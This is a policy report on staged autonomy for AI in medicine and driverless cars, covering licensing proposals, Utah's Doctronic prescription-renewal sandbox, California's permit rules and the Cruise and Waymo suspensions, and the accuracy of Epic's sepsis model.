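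Human review can introduce errors. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports that Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects human oversight to lower performance as models become more accurate. A clinician who overrules a system that is nearly always right will often be wrong. A hospital could test this for the alarm by comparing patient outcomes for the software alone, the nurse alone and the two together on the same cases. Agreement rates can't show whether review helps because they count every disagreement as a software error.

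### Licensing AI like a clinician

Medicine already gives clinicians more independence as they gain experience. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing clinical AI in a similar way. They were concerned with generative AI, which can perform many different tasks, whereas the FDA's device rules work best for a product with one narrow purpose. It can also be unclear who is accountable when one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it for medicine and a third adds tools.

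Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a licensing scheme in which an AI system would first take the equivalent of national board exams and then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system. Its license would specify which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow and could withdraw permission if performance fell below a threshold. The system would take updated tests every year. A licensing board could require corrections, put the system on probation or revoke its license.

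The alarm's exam would resemble a retrospective test, and its residency would cover the stages that require human approval. Its license might allow it to page the emergency team for adults but not for children, and not to adjust oxygen at all. This is staged autonomy described in familiar terms, and it suits software that does many things because each task can be licensed separately.

In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the proposal's flexibility but raised three objections: a central regulator would probably still have to assess each model's dangers before use, it is unclear whether licensing boards could develop the necessary expertise, and the question of who is liable for errors remains unresolved. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for high-risk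 tasks and restricted licenses, and shift liability to the developer as autonomy increases. IDx-DR's maker already accepts liability by contract, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes that arrangement as exceptional.

The comparison with clinicians also has limits. An exam samples a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners can assume that someone who passes has ordinary human abilities. A model may pass the same exam and then make a mistake that no medical graduate would make. That error can occur on the same day in every hospital that uses the model, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients. A developer can also replace a model overnight, so an annual test could leave a new version in use for months before anyone examined it. The license would therefore need its own change control plan to cover updates between tests.

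People with different aims support licensing. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel called for it in the medical journal JAMA because they believe autonomous systems need a fundamentally different regulatory framework. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI companies are lobbying for a single national license so that they don't need approval from each state.

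The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) makes the same comparison with clinicians but would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute wants to stop doctors from using such rules to block competition, which is a legitimate concern. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases may well appear only after the software is licensed, and the supermajority requirement would then make it harder for regulators to restrict the software.

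## How did Utah stage an AI system that renews prescriptions?

Utah has written staged autonomy for prescribing into a contract. Doctronic, a health technology company, makes software that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the state is satisfied with the results, physicians check renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and eventually check only a sample. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, called this the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. That describes the program's goal better than its first phase, which still relies on physicians to check every renewal.

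The program belongs to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under temporary relief from state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets its terms. Despite the agreement's title, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the division will not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when the software renews a prescription as agreed. Patients keep their right to sue for harm, and federal law still applies. But the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the agreement is the main written control on the software.

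### What the software may do

The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamin D and allergy tablets to blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and decides whether renewal fits clinical guidelines.

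A case can reach a physician in three ways. The patient can ask for one at any point, and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, can refer it back. The software must escalate a case if it finds conflicting information (such as a newer prescription at a different dose) or signs that the drug may be causing complications. It must also escalate cases whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't give their values.

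### Three phases of physician review

In phase one, a licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision afterward. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyze escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

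The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase:

- Phase one covers the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system successfully.
- Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician.
- Phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy.

It calls these measures benchmarks but sets no required value for any of them. The only numbers in the original gates are counts of patients, so the office has to judge whether the software performed well enough.

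Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals the software accepted and denied, the number physicians reviewed, and the agreement rate for each kind of decision. The report also includes user complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also tell the office about any adverse health outcome it learns of.

If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to correct the problem. The agreement becomes void if the company can't produce an adequate plan. Either party can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. These powers are strong, but no performance threshold triggers them, and the agreement has no rule for moving the software from phase two back to phase one. The office could add such a rule, because its director may amend the safety protocol in writing.

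### A separate gate for each group of drugs

The state later changed the requirements for moving from phase one to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve the move.

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The agreement signed in October said the first 250 patients in total, and the FAQ describes the per-class rule as a change to that agreement. Most likely, the state and the company already intended to use the stricter per-class rule in January and amended the contract later.

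Requiring 250 cases per group instead of 250 in total considerably improves the evidence. The drug list divides the medicines into nine classes, so 250 cases in total would have meant an average of about 28 per class. Even if all 28 were free of serious errors, an error rate of about 10% would remain plausible. With 250 cases free of serious errors in a class, the upper bound on that rate falls to 1.2% by the rule of three. If the new groups match the nine classes, all nine can advance only after at least 2,250 prescriptions.

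However, a class can contain very different drugs. The cardiovascular class includes statins, which lower cholesterol, and diuretics, which can disturb the body's salt balance. If 250 renewals were mostly for statins, they would provide little evidence about how the system handles diuretics. The FAQ also counts prescriptions, whereas the original agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

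### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

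For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply:

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 720 | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate: 280 | 193 | 87, where the physician saw no need to escalate |

For about 6.5% of all requested prescriptions, the software would therefore have issued a renewal when a physician wanted more information first. In phase two, such renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

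The 6.5% is a rate of disagreement, not of harm. A missing blood test might have turned out normal, and the physician might then have approved the same renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months after launch, says that Doctronic rated the disagreements for medical risk, from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

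A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually agreed with the software's recommendation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewal and both physicians wanted more information. But the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it did not cover renewals the first physician had approved, some of which a second physician might have questioned.

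In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, the office told the Medical Licensing Board that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The published results come from Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed the software's decisions and so were open to automation bias. The agreement would be encouraging if two physicians had independently judged the same random sample. Fierce Healthcare also cautioned that the sample was small. The office has since started an independent evaluation.

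The reviewers also judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the physician might both approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as agreement.

Doctronic's application to the program had cited a much higher figure, from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent-care clinicians deal with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient may have taken for years is still safe and useful. Agreement in the study also depended on what the researchers compared, since the software and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81% of cases.

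After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office, but a physician had authorized every renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as service in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Measuring safety first is sensible, but it means the state may have to decide whether to remove advance review before it knows whether the program helps patients take their medicines.

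### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They objected that they had learned of it only after it was live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also said that renewals are not routine paperwork, because a physician who renews a drug should check for side effects and new interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. The board warned that without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

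The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They called the board's role advisory and invited the board to review the data and future proposals. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

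The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since phase one already included the physician review that the board wanted. But this answer does not apply to phase two, in which no physician reviews the prescription before it goes out. For that phase, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

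The office addressed the board's medical argument more directly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6. Critics wanted the software to have access to each patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a recent blood test or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office replied that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone.

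According to the memo, the comparison has limits because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's software handles. The office still decided not to require full records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

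One of its arguments was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memo itself weakens this argument by saying that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests to statins, since metformin and several statins are on the list.

The memo also proposed stricter rules for the drugs that worried board members most. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures and new painkillers, and escalate the request if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. According to the FAQ, Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The board's criticism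 thus improved the program, although the state rejected the suspension.

### Scope creep and changes to the software

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two further concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she considered the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The state later listed her among its health care advisers.

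The office acted on the first concern. In its May memo, it objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

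The agreement also bars Doctronic from renewing drugs outside the list or offering services outside the proposal, and any amendment needs the director's written approval. These rules limit the software's tasks but place few limits on changes to the model. The proposal includes a promise to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and update its safety settings regularly, but the agreement sets no test that a new version must pass and doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after an update.

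Doctronic has a reason to make such changes. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. If an update eliminated all 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests but also approved a tenth of the 193 requests that physicians thought were rightly escalated, the number of renewals in which a physician wanted more information would rise from 65 to about 84. Patients would get faster service, but the earlier results would no longer describe the software in use. Mello's warning is well founded because the agreement stages autonomy without the kind of change control that the FDA expects in a device maker's plan.

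### What happened when the first term ended

The first term was due to end around October 24, 2026, 12 months after the last signature. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but according to the FAQ, the office may grant up to two. On October 24, the FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and did not report an extension. Whether the agreement was extended remains unconfirmed.

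No medication group is known to have reached phase two. In August, Fierce Healthcare described the program as still in phase one. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a physician still had to approve every recommendation. If no group advanced in the following weeks, the first term produced data only on software under full physician review.

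It is also unclear how many cases would be reviewed in phase two. The signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them, but Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would sample 10%. Full review applies unless the parties have amended this part of the agreement.

### How the later programs differ

Utah's next agreement for prescription renewals, with Legion Health, included numeric thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's software to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The software handles only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

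Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more programs that the state announced on October 5, 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health will go further than the renewal programs by diagnosing mild to moderate acne and prescribing new treatment. It will prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and only to adults.

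| Program | Condition for ending advance review | Review after that |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group and the office's approval, with no stated agreement rate | Every decision for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests with more than 98% agreement | 1,000 requests with more than 99% agreement, then monthly random samples |
| Nolla Health | Hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly review, then at least 10% a month |

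Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall below both numeric thresholds. The rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as agreed when either of two physicians approved it, but that would still fall below Legion's threshold. Legion's threshold may be too strict if careful physicians agree with one another less often than it requires, although its narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

Nolla has a lower threshold even though it starts new treatment, but two independent physicians must approve each prescription in its first stage, and the drugs are relatively low-risk. Nolla's software must also catch every hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to block the request or hand the patient to a person. This rule is more demanding when more such patients appear. If only 10 of 300 patients have a hard stop and the software catches all 10, it could still plausibly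 miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. Requiring a minimum number of hard-stop cases, some of which could be simulated, would make the gate stronger.

For programs that start new treatment, the FAQ requires a company to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the software then returns immediately to full physician review. Outside clinical and technical evaluators will also review new proposals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health to test AI tools and report their findings. These tests could provide evidence from institutions that don't sell the software.

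## How do regulators expand and withdraw permission for driverless cars?

California has rules for moving driverless cars back to an earlier phase, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic had no such rule for its software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used these rules against two robotaxi companies. In October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep running on other streets.

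### Three permits

California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to offer its cars to the public. The current rules date from April 28, 2026, when the state adopted the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For ordinary cars, the main conditions are:

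| Permit | Who sits in the driver's seat | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver who can take over immediately | Try the cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and show it can pay $5 million in damages |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | Drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver in the intended conditions |
| Deployment without a driver | Nobody | Drive 50,000 test miles without a driver, and submit a year's data on collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |

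Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each step. Every application must also describe a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of injury or death. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not charge them. Even with a deployment permit, a robotaxi company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to collect fares. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

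Few companies reach the final stage, deployment. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received a permit to test without a driver, and one or two with a current deployment permit.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles, by the rule of three. The deployment rules don't even require the miles to be crash-free, and they set no maximum crash rate. The requirement can expose a car that fails often, but the DMV has to judge everything else from the safety case and the test data. Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV has substantial discretion over whether to grant a permit. Officials can therefore reject a car that has the miles but drives badly, but an applicant can't know in advance what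 result would be good enough.

### Adding roads, speeds and weather

A deployment permit applies only within the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the company has designed it to drive. The company must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. It also has to explain what the car will do if conditions change during a trip, for example if fog becomes too thick.

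Regulators can expand a car's permission by widening its domain, without changing its level of autonomy. The DMV set different limits for Cruise and Waymo when it let them start commercial service in 2021, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*. Cruise could use surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Both could drive in light fog, but Cruise's cars could not drive in anything heavier than light rain.

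CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported that before November 21, 2025, Waymo's permitted area covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the city of Los Angeles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the permitted area that day, but Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to serve San Diego. The CPUC (2026) approved a Waymo filing on August 14, and the company expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego that month.

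Under the 2026 rules, a company must apply again before it deploys cars in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or at a different level of automation. It must also reapply to remove a restriction, such as one on rain, or to add a new model of car. It must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles in the new conditions. A company needs approval to raise its top speed only if the increase is more than 15 miles per hour, so one with a limit of 30 could apparently go to 45 without applying.

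Total mileage may be a poor measure of how a car handles the situations that matter most in a new domain. Suppose a car meets a construction closure once every 5,000 freeway miles, or about five times in 25,000 miles. Even if it handled all five correctly, it could still plausibly fail at up to 45% of closures. A better gate would require a minimum number of closures as well as miles.

The list of changes that need approval does not include new software. The company must certify that it will update the system when safety requires, but it can change how every car responds to traffic cones without a new application, as long as the permitted conditions stay the same. By contrast, the FDA's plans for medical devices include tests for each new version of the model. UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to assess each update's effect on safety and approved functions.

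### How many miles would show that the cars are safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

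A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into use. Regulators therefore have to rely on events more frequent than deaths, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and on evidence from simulations and test tracks. Relying on the more frequent events is reasonable only if a system that causes fewer minor crashes also causes fewer deaths. A car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at 65 miles per hour.

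### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence on those more frequent events comes from Waymo, although its own staff produced much of it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for the company, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The study compared Waymo's crashes, taken from reports that companies must file with the federal government, with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

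Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

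How safe Waymo's cars appear depends on which human drivers they are compared with. A national average would include rural highways where Waymo did not operate, so it is much fairer to compare driving in the same places and on the same types of road. But even this matched benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as older cars without automatic braking. If Waymo's cars beat it, replacing typical human driving with them would reduce injuries, but they may still be no safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Human crash data are also incomplete because people don't report every minor collision to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

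More recent figures are similar. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), offers a partial check on the company's numbers. Accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles was falling.

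The record is still too short to compare death rates. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would therefore have a better than even chance of driving that far without a death. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would not rule out a death rate nearly five times the human one.

The comparison also pools many versions of the software. Suppose an older version had 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million, and a new one then has eight in 5 million miles, or 1.6 per million. The new version's crash rate is twice as high, but the pooled rate rises only to 0.87. Examining the new version separately would reveal the increase but would not rule out chance. At the old rate, it would be expected to have four crashes in that distance, and it would have eight or more about one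 time in 20. Pooling can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are now, if the early crashes came from faults it has since corrected.

The driving conditions also changed when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, ten months after the data in the peer-reviewed comparison ended. The results are good evidence about city streets but weak evidence about freeways, where the company's most serious regulatory problem appeared.

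### Cruise and the missing video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permission within weeks of its largest expansion. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo run driverless taxi services throughout San Francisco. Eight days later, the DMV ordered Cruise to halve its driverless fleet there, as Mission Local's *Cruise robotaxis grounded by DMV* (2023) reported. A group of its cars had stopped at once and blocked traffic in North Beach, and a fire truck had hit another Cruise car, injuring the passenger.

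On October 2, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. It then detected a collision and tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a crash. But the pedestrian was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour.

The DMV accused Cruise of initially showing investigators only the first part of the video, without the dragging. Officials said they had learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown DMV staff the full video several times on October 3. In November 2024, however, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that its written report to the federal road safety agency had left out the dragging.

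The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24, with no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). In effect, the DMV moved the company from the last step of the permit sequence back to the first.

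In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision like this one instead of pulling over. The update addressed the immediate fault, but the DMV could not tell from it whether Cruise's future reports would be complete.

### Waymo and the construction zones

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Potter reports that the federal recall filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gave two possible causes: the software either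 failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The agency said the incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May.

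Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car collided with anything. The DMV could still act because the 2026 rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete. Cars moving at freeway speed near construction workers on foot plausibly meet that definition.

An incursion without a collision also doesn't count as a crash, so Waymo's injury statistics could remain excellent while its cars kept driving into places where people were working. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly said that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers according to the data, but that they often fail to understand context.

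The DMV's response to Waymo was narrower than its response to Cruise. Waymo kept its permits and its service on surface streets, and it could continue testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Cruise, by contrast, had initially planned to keep operating elsewhere after its California suspension.

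The narrower response to Waymo makes sense on the known facts. Waymo's failures involved a particular type of road, so excluding that type of road from its domain removed most of the danger. Cruise's alleged misrepresentation cast doubt on everything the company had told the DMV, and a limit on speed or location would not have resolved that doubt. Still, the case for acting earlier against Waymo is fairly strong. Its cars had been entering closed work zones for months, and the summer's update went out to the whole fleet without having to pass any public test.

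### What a rule for stepping back needs

In both cases, an official had to judge that the cars had become too dangerous. A written trigger would make that decision faster and more predictable. For example, if a car enters an active freeway closure after an update meant to prevent this, every car running that software could be required to have a safety driver on freeways. The requirement would last until the company has shown that the fault is fixed. This rule would have applied on November 5, six days before the DMV's order. A freak event might sometimes trigger it, but the disruption would be limited because the cars could still operate on other streets.

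The grounds for suspending a permit have to cover more than crashes so that officials can act before anyone is hurt. California already lets the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, deploys functions it did not disclose, or has an open federal recall of its driving system. A suspension for an open recall applies only to the affected cars.

Someone other than the company also needs the power to act immediately. Waymo paused voluntarily in May, but it had a strong commercial reason to return. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that freeways matter because airport trips make up so much of the market. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can skip this if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days,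 but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The 2026 rules also let the DMV match its response to the problem. It can cut the number of cars, bar them from an area or type of road, shorten operating hours or require a person in the car. These options matter because a regulator that can only close the whole service may hesitate to act on early warnings.

These powers depend on the DMV knowing what happened. Companies must file crash reports, and each car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, which the company must keep for three years. But in the Cruise case, the dragging happened after the first impact, so those data would not have revealed it. The DMV can request video, but it has to know that there is video worth requesting.

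Near misses are harder to find. The routine reports for deployed driverless cars cover collisions, stranded vehicles and miles traveled. If a car drives through a closed work zone and out again, the DMV may learn of it only from a police notice, a complaint or a video on social media. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If companies also had to report every entry into a closed road, the DMV would learn of those no officer saw and could compare the number before and after an update.

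The company also needs to know how to regain permission. Before lifting a restriction, the DMV requires data on how the company has addressed the problem, but the rules set no numerical threshold. The DMV could require 300 consecutive closures without an incursion on a single software version, with safety drivers on board. Any closure at which the driver had to intervene would count as a failure. Passing would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. If cars met one closure every 5,000 miles, the test would take 1.5 million miles of ordinary driving, so Waymo would probably need to seek out construction zones or build realistic ones on a test track.

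## Which assumptions of stable performance fail after deployment?

Waymo's good record on city streets did not carry over to construction zones on freeways. Statisticians call this kind of difference between test cases and cases in use a distribution shift. Such a shift can make a model less reliable even if nobody has changed the model. The intensive care alarm predicts instability from inputs such as heart rate and blood pressure. If the hospital opens a transplant unit, the alarm will receive combinations of inputs that were rare in its tests (covariate shift). If doctors adopt a drug that slows the heart, the same heart rate will indicate a different risk than before (concept drift).

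Anyone who approves software based on past tests assumes that these shifts will stay small, that the software does not alter the outcomes it predicts, that staff could still do the work without it, and that they will use it only in the ways its maker tested. The evidence against these assumptions ranges from large hospital studies to simulations, so some failures are much better documented than others.

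### New patients resemble the test patients

Epic Systems, whose health record software serves 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes to give early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

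In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The tool raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could help most.

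Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which should produce more false alarms. But a low threshold should also catch more real cases, and the software missed two-thirds of them. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with 4% fewer deaths among sepsis patients. This is evidence about patient outcomes, which a model with mediocre accuracy could still improve by prompting useful care. But an association at one health system may have other causes.

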